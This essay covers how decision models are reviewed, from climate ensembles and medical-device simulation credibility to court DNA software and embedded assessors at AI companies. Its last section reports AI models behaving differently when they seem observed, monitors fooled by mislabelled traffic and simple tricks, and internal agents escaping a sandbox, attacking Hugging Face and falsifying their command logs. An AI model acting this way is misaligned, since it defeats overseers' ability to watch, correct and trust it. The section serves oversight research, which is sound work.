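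Equal weights would make more sense if the models were unrelated. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) traces the ancestry of 167 models, mainly through their atmosphere code. In a 2023 presentation of the work, Kuma counted 12 main families. Three families supplied about 70% of the model runs in the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), up from 52% for the top three in the previous phase. These families are widespread partly because their code is public or widely licensed, so other centres can build on it whether or not it is the best.

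Pennell and Reichler had earlier estimated from the output of 24 climate models that the collection was worth about eight independent models. In the formula above, this corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.09, so even a low average can reduce the effective number of models in a large collection by more than half.

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, gave less weight to models that match past observations badly or resemble other models closely. The weight of model i is proportional to

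exp(−(D_i/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(S_ij/σ_S)²))

D_i is the distance between model i's output and past observations, and S_ij is the distance between models i and j. The sum runs over all the other models. The two σ values set how small these distances must be to count as close. An exact copy has a distance of 0 and adds 1 to the denominator, while a very different model adds almost nothing. Two identical models that resemble no others therefore each get half the weight that one would get alone.

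To test this, the researchers entered another run of a model as if it were a new model. The original weight of MIROC6, a Japanese model with few close relatives, fell by almost half. The weight of the German model MPI-ESM1-2-HR fell by only about 20%, because several related models had already lowered it. Most of the other models that lost weight shared components with the German one, but one had no obvious connection to it. A weakness of judging by output is that two models may each lose weight for agreeing, even if their teams reached similar results independently.

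The weights lowered projected end-of-century warming under very high emissions from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C, relative to 1995–2014, mainly because several models that project strong warming matched past observations poorly. To check whether weighting improves projections, Brunner and colleagues treated each of 27 older models in turn as if it were the real climate. The weights usually improved the projection but made it worse in about 15% of cases.

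Kuma and colleagues instead based weights on shared code. They gave each family's oldest ancestor the same weight and divided that weight among its descendants. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was 0.47 °C higher in CMIP6 than in the previous phase in a simple average. Weighting by code reduced the gap to 0.06 °C, so much of the apparent change may have come from which families contributed the most models. But it widened the gap in the initial heating effect of the extra carbon dioxide. It can also penalise a centre that adopted another centre's code for its quality.

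Weighting the models differently cannot make up for a process that all of them leave out. Williamson and colleagues list such omissions among the dangers of drawing conclusions from a collection of current models.

### When a median helps

As with IBM's endorsers, a dishonest party can shift an average more easily than a median. Suppose spraying prevents 60% of malaria cases in a district, and five independent models estimate 57, 59, 60, 62 and 64%. The average is 60.4 and the median is 60. If a net manufacturer runs the fifth model and reports 5 instead of 64, the average drops to 48.6, but the median only to 59. Even with two false reports out of five, the median stays within the range of the honest figures, but three dishonest parties can choose the result.

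A median does not protect against an error that most of the models share. Suppose three of the five teams copied the same outdated settings, which halve the estimated effect of spraying. The models might then report 29, 30, 31, 58 and 61%. The median is 31, further from the truth than the average of 41.8, because it discounts the two correct results as outliers. All five teams reported honestly, and rerunning each model would give the same result. The best clue to the error is the gap between 31 and 58, which the ministry cannot see if it receives only the median.

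A ministry that knows which teams share settings could first take the median within each family of models and then the median of the families. If three related models have a median of 30 and two unrelated models report 58 and 61, the grouped median is 58. But grouping gives more influence to each unrelated model. If the related models correctly reported 57, 59 and 60, and the other two teams both lied and reported 5, the ordinary median would be 57 and the grouped one would be 5. The ministry therefore has to judge whether shared mistakes or dishonest teams are the greater risk.

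## Reviewing whether a simulation is fit for a decision

To find out which model has the right settings for spraying, a health ministry needs someone to examine the models and compare them with real-world observations. It can't find this out by taking a vote or a median among them. Engineers who simulate aircraft, bridges and implants have a routine for these checks, and the US medical device regulator recommends it to companies that use simulations to support an application.

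### From equations to observations

*In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains the routine for reviewing simulations of medical products, which starts with checking the code. A simulation usually divides space into small cells and time into short steps, so its answer is approximate. Engineers run it on a problem with a known exact answer and measure how the error shrinks as the cells get smaller. With many methods, halving the width of the cells should cut the error to a quarter. If the error only halves with one of these methods, the code probably contains a mistake.

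Few realistic problems have known answers, but engineers can construct problems that do. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes the method of manufactured solutions, in which engineers choose an answer and put it into the equations to find the problem it solves.

The next step is to estimate the numerical error in the actual problem, where nobody knows the exact answer. Suppose a simulated blood pump raises the pressure by 116 units on a coarse grid, 104 when the cells are half as wide, and 101 when they are a quarter as wide. The changes are 12 and 3, so the second is a quarter of the first. If the pattern continues, further refinement will lower the answer by 3/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 and so on, which adds up to 1. The exact solution of the equations is therefore about 100, and the result on the finest grid is about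 1% too high.

Only after these two steps do engineers compare the model with observations, using data that nobody used to tune it. Viceconti and colleagues split the difference between a measurement O and a prediction Ô into three parts:

O − Ô = α + ε + ν

α comes from uncertain data, ε from missing or mistaken science and ν from numerical approximation. If α averages out over many experiments and the earlier steps have shown that ν is small, the average difference between the model and the experiments is a fair estimate of ε. If engineers skip those steps, errors can cancel. A coarse grid might overstate damage to blood cells by 20% while a poor formula understates it by about as much, and the model would match the experiment despite both errors.

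Engineers also have to estimate the uncertainty in both the prediction and the measurement. If a model's predictions could be off by half, they will agree with almost any experiment, so agreement is weak evidence for the model.

Finally, reviewers judge whether the evidence applies to the intended use. A team might test a model of a hip implant on synthetic bone in a laboratory and then use it for patients whose bones vary in stiffness. Viceconti and colleagues point out that even a model that passed every test can lead to the wrong conclusion if the team also misjudges how many steps a patient takes in a year. The Kenyan malaria model had a similar weakness, because field results for nets and spraying used together provided little evidence about either one alone.

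### Asking for more evidence when more is at stake

Reviewers need a way to decide how much checking of a model is enough. For medical devices, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard V&V 40, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), ties the required credibility to how heavily a decision relies on the model and to the consequences if the decision is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on this standard in its guidance for manufacturers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

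In a webinar on the guidance, the FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) advised companies to begin with a narrow question about the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. A better question is whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst load that engineers expect. The company then describes the model's role alongside any laboratory, animal or clinical evidence, and rates two things. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the simulation, and decision consequence is how much harm a wrong answer could do. Goodin and Taskin (2026), two engineers at the simulation company SimuTech, combine them as follows in *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps*:

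| Decision consequence | Low influence | Medium influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A higher score calls for more rigorous evidence. For physical tests, Pathmanathan gives three levels: one sample, several samples but too few for statistics, and a statistically relevant number. The guidance doesn't specify which level a particular device needs. The company has to justify its choice, and the FDA recommends that it present its plan for feedback before doing the work.

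Companies can lower the score by giving the model a smaller role. In a worked example from ASME (2026), a simulation identifies the worst-case size of a knee-implant part so that engineers know which size to fatigue-test. The simulation would have much more influence if it replaced the test.

The ratings can also be manipulated. Goodin and Taskin describe a model of blood flow in a heart with an implanted pump, where a bad prediction could contribute to clots or death. The model's developers rated its influence as low because animal and clinical trials would follow, and this lowered the score to 3. If a company later cut back those trials because the simulation looked good, it would need to raise the rating and collect more evidence.

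Reviewers who have a score still have to decide how closely the model must match the measurements. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* says this decision is often subjective, even after careful work on the uncertainties, and argues that the allowed difference should depend on the risk.

### A blood pump that needed more tests

A pump that supports a failing heart can tear red blood cells, which is called haemolysis. Engineers often estimate the damage D with a formula fitted to experiments:

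D = A × τ^β × t^α

Here, τ is the shear stress on the blood, t is how long the blood is exposed to it, and A, β and α are fitted constants. Small errors in the flow can cause larger errors in the predicted damage. If β is 2.4, overstating the stress by 10% overstates the damage by about 26%.

The FDA designed a simple centrifugal pump and a nozzle so that researchers could test simulations against shared measurements. Malinauskas and colleagues (2017) report that more than 20 independent groups simulated the devices. The FDA (2026) offers the data for early testing, before a company assesses a model of its own device.

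Goodin and Taskin use the pump to illustrate V&V 40, with made-up figures for the blood damage. The pump supports a patient's heart for a short time, pumping 2 to 6 litres a minute, and the engineers must decide whether it damages too much blood. They have laboratory results for three operating conditions but rely on the simulation alone for two more extreme ones. They rate the simulation's influence on the decision as high. They also rate the consequence of a wrong decision as high, because a patient with a harmful pump might need surgery to replace it. The two ratings together give a score of 5.

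The engineers test the code on published benchmark problems and estimate the grid error for both the flow and the blood damage. They photograph particles in a blood-like fluid to measure its speed inside the pump, and they measure damage in human or pig blood. They repeat each experiment five times per condition, then vary the uncertain inputs at random to see how much the predictions vary. For comparison, they run a pump that doctors already use, and they set the acceptable level of damage at 1.

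The damage is acceptable in the first tested condition, but the uncertainty ranges for the other two extend above 1. One untested condition looks safe if the model's error there is similar to its error in the first condition. The uncertainty for the other untested condition is too large to tell whether it is safe. The simulation therefore can't show that the pump is safe over its whole range, and the company needs more evidence, such as animal tests.

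It is risky to assume that a simulation's error will be similar in a condition that hasn't been tested. *Hemolysis at low blood flow rates* compared simulations and laboratory tests of a blood pump, the DP3. The simulation predicted 2.5 times as much blood damage at 1 litre a minute as at 4, but the measured damage was 6.2 times as much. If engineers had scaled the simulation to match the measurements at 4 litres a minute, it would have predicted only about 40% of the measured damage at 1 litre a minute.

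### Learned replacements for simulations

V&V 40 works best for models based on known physics, partly because their errors usually grow gradually outside the tested range. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that treats metal as a perfect spring. The model works well until the metal starts to deform permanently, and then its predictions get steadily worse. There is no general reason to expect a neural network's errors to grow so gradually.

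The FDA's device guidance does not cover models that rely only on machine learning. In January 2025, the agency proposed a similar scheme for AI models that support decisions about drugs. This scheme also combines model influence with decision consequence, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). It helps a company decide how much evidence it needs, but not how to show that a learned model will work in new conditions.

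Jakeman and colleagues address this problem for networks that learn, speed up or improve physical simulations. They illustrate their 16 recommendations with the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. A network learns from a simplified ice simulator to predict how fast the ice moves, given its thickness and friction with the ground. Scientists then adjust the friction to match satellite-era speeds, test the model on recent changes in the glacier, and use it to predict how much ice will remain in 2100.

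A good test score usually means that the network can predict simulator runs that were not in its training data. The score does not measure errors in the simulator, which the network has learned to copy. It is also weak evidence of the network's accuracy for 2100, when conditions may be unlike any in the training data.

An example shows how large this second problem can be. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², but all the data have x between 0 and 1. The best straight line is y = x − 1/6, and it explains about 94% of the variation in new data from the same range. At x = 3, it predicts about 2.8, but the true value is 9. Testing the line on more data from the original range would not reveal this error.

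Jakeman and colleagues therefore ask modellers to state the conditions under which they trained, tuned and tested a model, and the conditions under which they will use it. They also recommend training the model several times with different data samples and random starting points, and reporting how much the results vary. Most neural networks have no known rate at which their errors should shrink, so they have no equivalent to the grid test, and repeated training partly makes up for this. The trained versions may still share a mistake, as related climate models can.

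They also want comparisons with good conventional methods that include the full cost of training. They cite a review of 76 papers on machine learning for fluid equations, in which 79% claimed to beat standard methods but had used weak ones for comparison. Among 232 abstracts, 94.8% reported only positive results. A buyer who relied on published papers would therefore get too favourable an impression of machine learning.

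Viceconti and colleagues recommend never trusting a prediction outside the tested range of inputs when a model combines known science with fitted parts. That is sensible for a blood pump, because engineers can run more tests. But it would rule out many climate forecasts, which are meant to predict conditions nobody has observed, so forecasters have to use physics to justify going beyond the data.

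### Relying on other people's understanding

Reviewing a large simulation also takes more knowledge than any one person has. Climate models contain millions of lines of code for the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Altuntas and colleagues note that experts have no standard way to analyse the output, so what each expert examines tends to depend on their interests and training.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that much scientific knowledge depends on trusting other people. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If knowing a result means having all the evidence for it, none of them knew what they had found. Hardwig thought it more reasonable to say that a person can know something by trusting others who have the evidence, or that the group knows it together.

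This kind of trust is reasonable only if the others are competent and honest and someone has checked each part. Morrison, a former US health regulator, says the agency relied on "social trust" in the companies it regulated.

Specialists who each review one part of a model can also miss errors that involve several parts. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg have argued that the components of a climate model become so closely adjusted to one another that scientists often can't trace an error to one of them. A flaw in the cloud component might offset a flaw in the ocean component, and the specialists on each could approve their own part without noticing. Some reviewers therefore have to test the whole model, even if none of them understands all of it.

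### Imperial College's COVID-19 model

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the coronavirus. The report influenced the government's move towards a lockdown, but outsiders could not see the code behind the prediction. The team released a cleaned-up version of the code in late April.

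Programmers soon complained that the code was old, hard to follow and poorly tested. They also found that it could give different results when run twice with the same random seed. Some wanted the government to disregard the model. The team replied that the model was meant to be random and that they averaged over many runs. This was a fair defence of the averages, but unexplained differences between runs that should be identical make programming mistakes harder to find.

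Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then reran the model. According to the University of Cambridge, he had co-founded CODECHECK, in which an independent researcher runs the code behind a study. Authors supply the code, data and instructions, the checker runs the code and writes a certificate, and a publisher oversees the process (CODECHECK, 2024).

CODECHECK (2020) published the certificate for Report 9 on 29 May. Eglen wrote in it that the results were reproducible, according to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*. The numbers were close to the originals but not identical. The public version averaged ten runs and used an open population map because the original was not public. Its developers had also changed how the program assigned people to places, so that it gave the same result every time for a given seed and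 number of processor threads.

A successful rerun could not show whether the team had chosen the right inputs. *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, by researchers in Edinburgh, also reproduced the March predictions. But it found that the model would have forecast the epidemic well only with a higher initial R0, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune.

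Imperial College London slightly overstated the Edinburgh work by presenting it as confirmation in *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*. The Edinburgh researchers chose the higher R0 after seeing what happened, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would have been. They also used Imperial's code, so they could have inherited its mistakes. But access to the code let them publish results for the later course of the epidemic that Report 9 had left out, including a prediction that adding school closures to distancing could reduce the first wave but lead to more deaths overall.

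### Hurricane models in Florida

Insurers in Florida set their rates partly with computer models that simulate many thousands of hurricanes. For each storm, a model estimates the wind at a house, the damage and the insurer's loss. It multiplies each loss by the storm's yearly probability and adds up the results. If a storm has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost the insurer $50,000, it adds $500 to the expected annual loss.

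Homeowners pay higher premiums when hurricane models overestimate losses, but the companies that build the models treat them as trade secrets. In 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers, Florida created the Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to review the models. Its members include experts in weather, statistics, engineering, computing and insurance, as well as the state's insurance consumer advocate.

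A company that wants approval publishes a long description of its model and the results of set test cases. A professional team then visits the company. It includes a meteorologist, a structural engineer, a statistician, an actuary and a computer scientist, and each examines a different part of the model against the commission's published standards. The team can see code and data that the public can't, and must keep this material confidential. The commission can discuss trade secrets in a closed session but holds the rest of its review in public. Insurers can use the model for their rates only if the commission accepts it.

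The review covers scientific assumptions as well as code. In 2006, the modelling company RMS began basing its loss estimates on the hurricanes it expected over the next five years rather than on the long-term record. This raised expected losses by about 40% on average in Florida and nearby regions. Florida's commission did not accept the five-year outlook for setting rates, and RMS supplied a version based on the historical record.

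Outsiders still have to trust a small group of reviewers, and accepted models can estimate different losses for the same house. Florida has partly addressed this by funding its own model, developed by a team led by Florida International University, which regulators can use for comparison. But severe hurricanes are rare, so no reviewer has enough data to show which model is right about the worst storms.

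### DNA software in US courts

When several people have touched a gun, a sample from it may contain a mixture of their DNA. Software can estimate how strongly the mixture points to a suspect by calculating a likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed / probability if an unrelated person did

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed, not that the suspect is 1,000 times as likely to be guilty as innocent.

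Nobody can measure the true likelihood ratio for a crime scene sample, but laboratories can test a program on mixtures they made themselves. If the program's ratios are right, at most one unrelated person in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. Tests like this can show that a program's ratios are too high, and reading the code can show why. Reading the code can also uncover faults in unusual cases that the tests left out.

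Defendants have had mixed success in getting the code. In 2015, a California appeals court refused to order disclosure of the code for TrueAllele, a Cybergenetics program. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to it in *State v. Pickett*, under a protective order limiting who could see the material and what they could do with it. Cybergenetics had offered to let an expert inspect the code, but the expert could take only handwritten notes and would be liable for $1 million if secrets leaked. The company's founder said that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The court did not rule on whether the program was reliable, which the code was supposed to help determine.

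In 2016, the federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered New York City's medical examiner to give the defence the code of its DNA analysis program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. Nathan Adams, the defence expert who reviewed the code, found that the program sometimes dropped part of the DNA data from its calculation. The laboratory's published description had not mentioned this. The laboratory said that the effect was small. A protective order kept the code secret until 2017, when Caproni lifted it at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. By then, the laboratory had used the tool in more than 1,000 cases and had switched to another program for new ones.

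Florida's system avoids some of these problems because experts review a hurricane model before insurers use it, and one review covers every homeowner. In the New York case, the review came years after the laboratory began using the program, at the request of one defendant's lawyers. If a protective order prevents an expert from sharing what they found, the next defendant has to persuade another judge and pay another expert to look for the same fault.

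## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Florida's reviewers visit the companies that build hurricane models and read code that the public never sees. In 2026, for similar reasons, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting assessors into their offices. These are outside organisations that examine an AI developer's systems and practices. The first visits were short, and broader agreements took effect from the autumn. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call the arrangement an embedded assessment when the assessor has much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually on site. They point out that inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

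### What each level of access can test

An assessor with the least access can only send prompts to the model and read its answers. That is enough to test whether the finished model can help someone write malware, or whether it refuses, but it is weaker evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a study by the nonprofit Transluce that gave models the same tasks but changed who they seemed to be talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but they are harder to spot in newer models, whose written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person.

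An assessor who can see inside the model has more evidence to work with. This level of access can include the raw reasoning a model writes before it answers, its activations and its weights. Charnock and colleagues cite a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, in which access to a model's reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%. With the weights, an assessor can also retrain the model to find out whether it was hiding an ability.

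Training records can show how a model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, describes three kinds of record in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). Checkpoints saved during training can reveal a tendency, such as seeking power, that appeared midway and was later no longer visible. The training data and the model's practice attempts can show whether training rewarded the behaviour, and whether the cause was one broken dataset or a pressure across hundreds of tasks. A log of the company's decisions shows how it responded to warning signs. For example, engineers who notice alarming reasoning might add training examples with nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds they have more or less trained the model to write reasoning that looks harmless. Apollo Research concedes that nobody yet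 knows how much of this is too much.

Outside assessors need access to staff and documents to check a company's claims about its safeguards. Prompting a model can't test, for example, whether the company would catch one of its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) doing something dangerous. Assessors can use incident logs to check how quickly reviewers acted on past alarms, and employees can tell them what the documents leave out.

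Assessors can test most directly on the live system, since documents may be out of date and employees may be mistaken. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors agents inside Anthropic. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing one setting made the system mislabel an agent's traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. The system also missed work that agents handed to other agents, and simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors even when METR warned them of the attack. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Even an assessor with this much access would need something else, such as a cryptographic proof, to show customers that the model it tested is the one answering them.

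### The Hugging Face incident

Until recently, companies usually gave outside assessors the finished model shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of internal models in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. Agents escaped through a flaw in a service that supplied software packages and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

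Testing the final version could not have prevented this, because the attack happened much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument and adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests, where OpenAI needed them most. The percentage of traffic missed is also a poor measure of the risk missed. In ten million agent runs, 0.1% would be 10,000 runs, and those could be the most dangerous ones.

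METR had found similar gaps at Anthropic, so an embedded assessor might have found this one, but only if it had thought to ask about those tests.

The investigation afterwards was also difficult. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned two days at OpenAI and stayed for six. They examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, mostly with AI tools that were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. They could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. They estimated that 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and found signs that agents had falsified the record of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. Storing the transcripts on a ledger would not have prevented this falsification, because the entries were false when the agents made them.

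### From pledges to agreements

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down and proposed that outside evaluators work inside them to check that they did. Krywko reports that Amodei promised evaluators the right to publish and access comparable to what Anthropic's own risk teams have. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access", and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

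The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also calls on them to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. Desai objects that it does not define who may do the assessing or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different degrees of rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from rules that favoured accreditation, but the gap is real. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, is more hostile to the accord in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* and cites recent firings at OpenAI as evidence of the danger.

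Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their own terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for Goodfire and METR.

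| Arrangement | What the assessor examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Its own reports, with redactions but no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Two reports, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The insides of models during training | Findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
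| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of monitoring planned | Its own findings, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, covering released models only |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. The arrangement has no announced end date. Apollo Research also has a team of six, but its work will last four months. Transluce's will last six weeks, starting in early December. If Apollo's team works full time, it will do about 24 person-months of work, more than 30 times as much as METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic.

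Anthropic and OpenAI can both remove material from the reports. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic's terms, which limit redactions to narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research and Transluce can both tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI can also request a delay before publication.

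Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face were internal, so if Transluce found similar behaviour in an unreleased model, the public would not learn of it from the report. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take concerns directly to the committee.

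According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need to find the logs or get OpenAI's confirmation before publishing this. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

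Critics argue this falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI has plausibly met the White House accord but not Altman's earlier, stronger promise. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

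OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and covering some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be accurate for the chosen topics, but an assessor confined to them is less likely to find a problem that nobody anticipated when drawing up the agreement.

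### How METR and Apollo Research work

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asks how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The process went roughly as follows:

1. METR examined non-public evidence inside the company.
2. It drew conclusions about the risk, though both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.
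3. Anthropic removed non-public information from the report.
4. METR published the rest, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and disclosed which conclusions depended on missing material.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have agreed with METR's. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which seems broader than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier, though the report may have come under separate terms.

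METR's planned work at OpenAI is closer to a search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Within one large training run, METR will choose its own priorities, sample checkpoints, read the model's practice attempts and the monitoring records, and design experiments to provoke misbehaviour. It can adjust the search as it learns more.

Apollo Research starts from what the developer claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's stated safety claims and publish the result. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developers' control over it or its successors:

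1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Stating the claims in advance makes it harder for a company to reinterpret them after seeing the results. But some claims are much easier to disprove than to confirm. One clear attempt would disprove the third claim. But if one run in 100,000 contained an attempt, an assessor who read 10,000 random transcripts would have only about a 10% chance of finding one.

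Confidence in the third claim therefore depends on the fourth. If automated monitors catch 80% of attempts and their misses are independent, the chance of missing five attempts in a row is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. But a model that has found one way past the monitors will probably use it again, so the misses may be far from independent. Five attempts can then give the monitors little more chance of noticing a problem than one attempt would, just as several related climate models can provide little more evidence than one.

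### What outsiders want from the agreements

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions for developers and assessors to settle beforehand, with options and a recommendation for each:

1. What should assessors examine? At a minimum, they should cover the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and whether the models themselves are aligned.
2. How should they gather information? They should have the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work, and the company should give reasons for any refusal.
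3. How long should assessments last? They should be continuous, with repeated shorter reviews as a stopgap.
4. When should they take place? Serious incidents and major changes should prompt extra investigations. The paper also lists unannounced visits as an option.
5. What terms should apply? The two sides should agree on access, security, independence and legal protection in advance.
6. What should become public? Assessors should publish detailed reports at least every quarter.
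7. Who should hear about serious problems? A named senior employee should respond to the findings, the board should hear about unresolved concerns, and a government body should eventually step in if the board fails to act.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to these recommendations than OpenAI's pilots do, mainly because it is ongoing and broader.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions for placing outside assessors inside AI companies. Assessors should be independent of the company. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise. Assessors should be open about their methods, access and findings, and able to speak to the board unfiltered. They should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Their access should match that of highly privileged employees.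 The letter has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people at METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who do this work and would benefit if companies adopted the conditions.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, is more cautious about the idea. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that even with a better scope, it is notoriously hard to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want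 to measure.

### Who chooses and pays the assessors

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. An assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it takes no money.

METR takes no money from Anthropic for the work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*, reports that METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI provides the computing, equipment and workspace and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Apollo Research's published norms, by contrast, allow it to charge the companies it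 assesses market rates, provided that the fee never depends on the results. The norms also exclude anyone with a financial interest in a company from its assessment.

Other assessors have closer business ties. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contract work. The work could still make the models safer, but it isn't much of an outside check. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. This seems to conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that assessors have no other significant business with the company.

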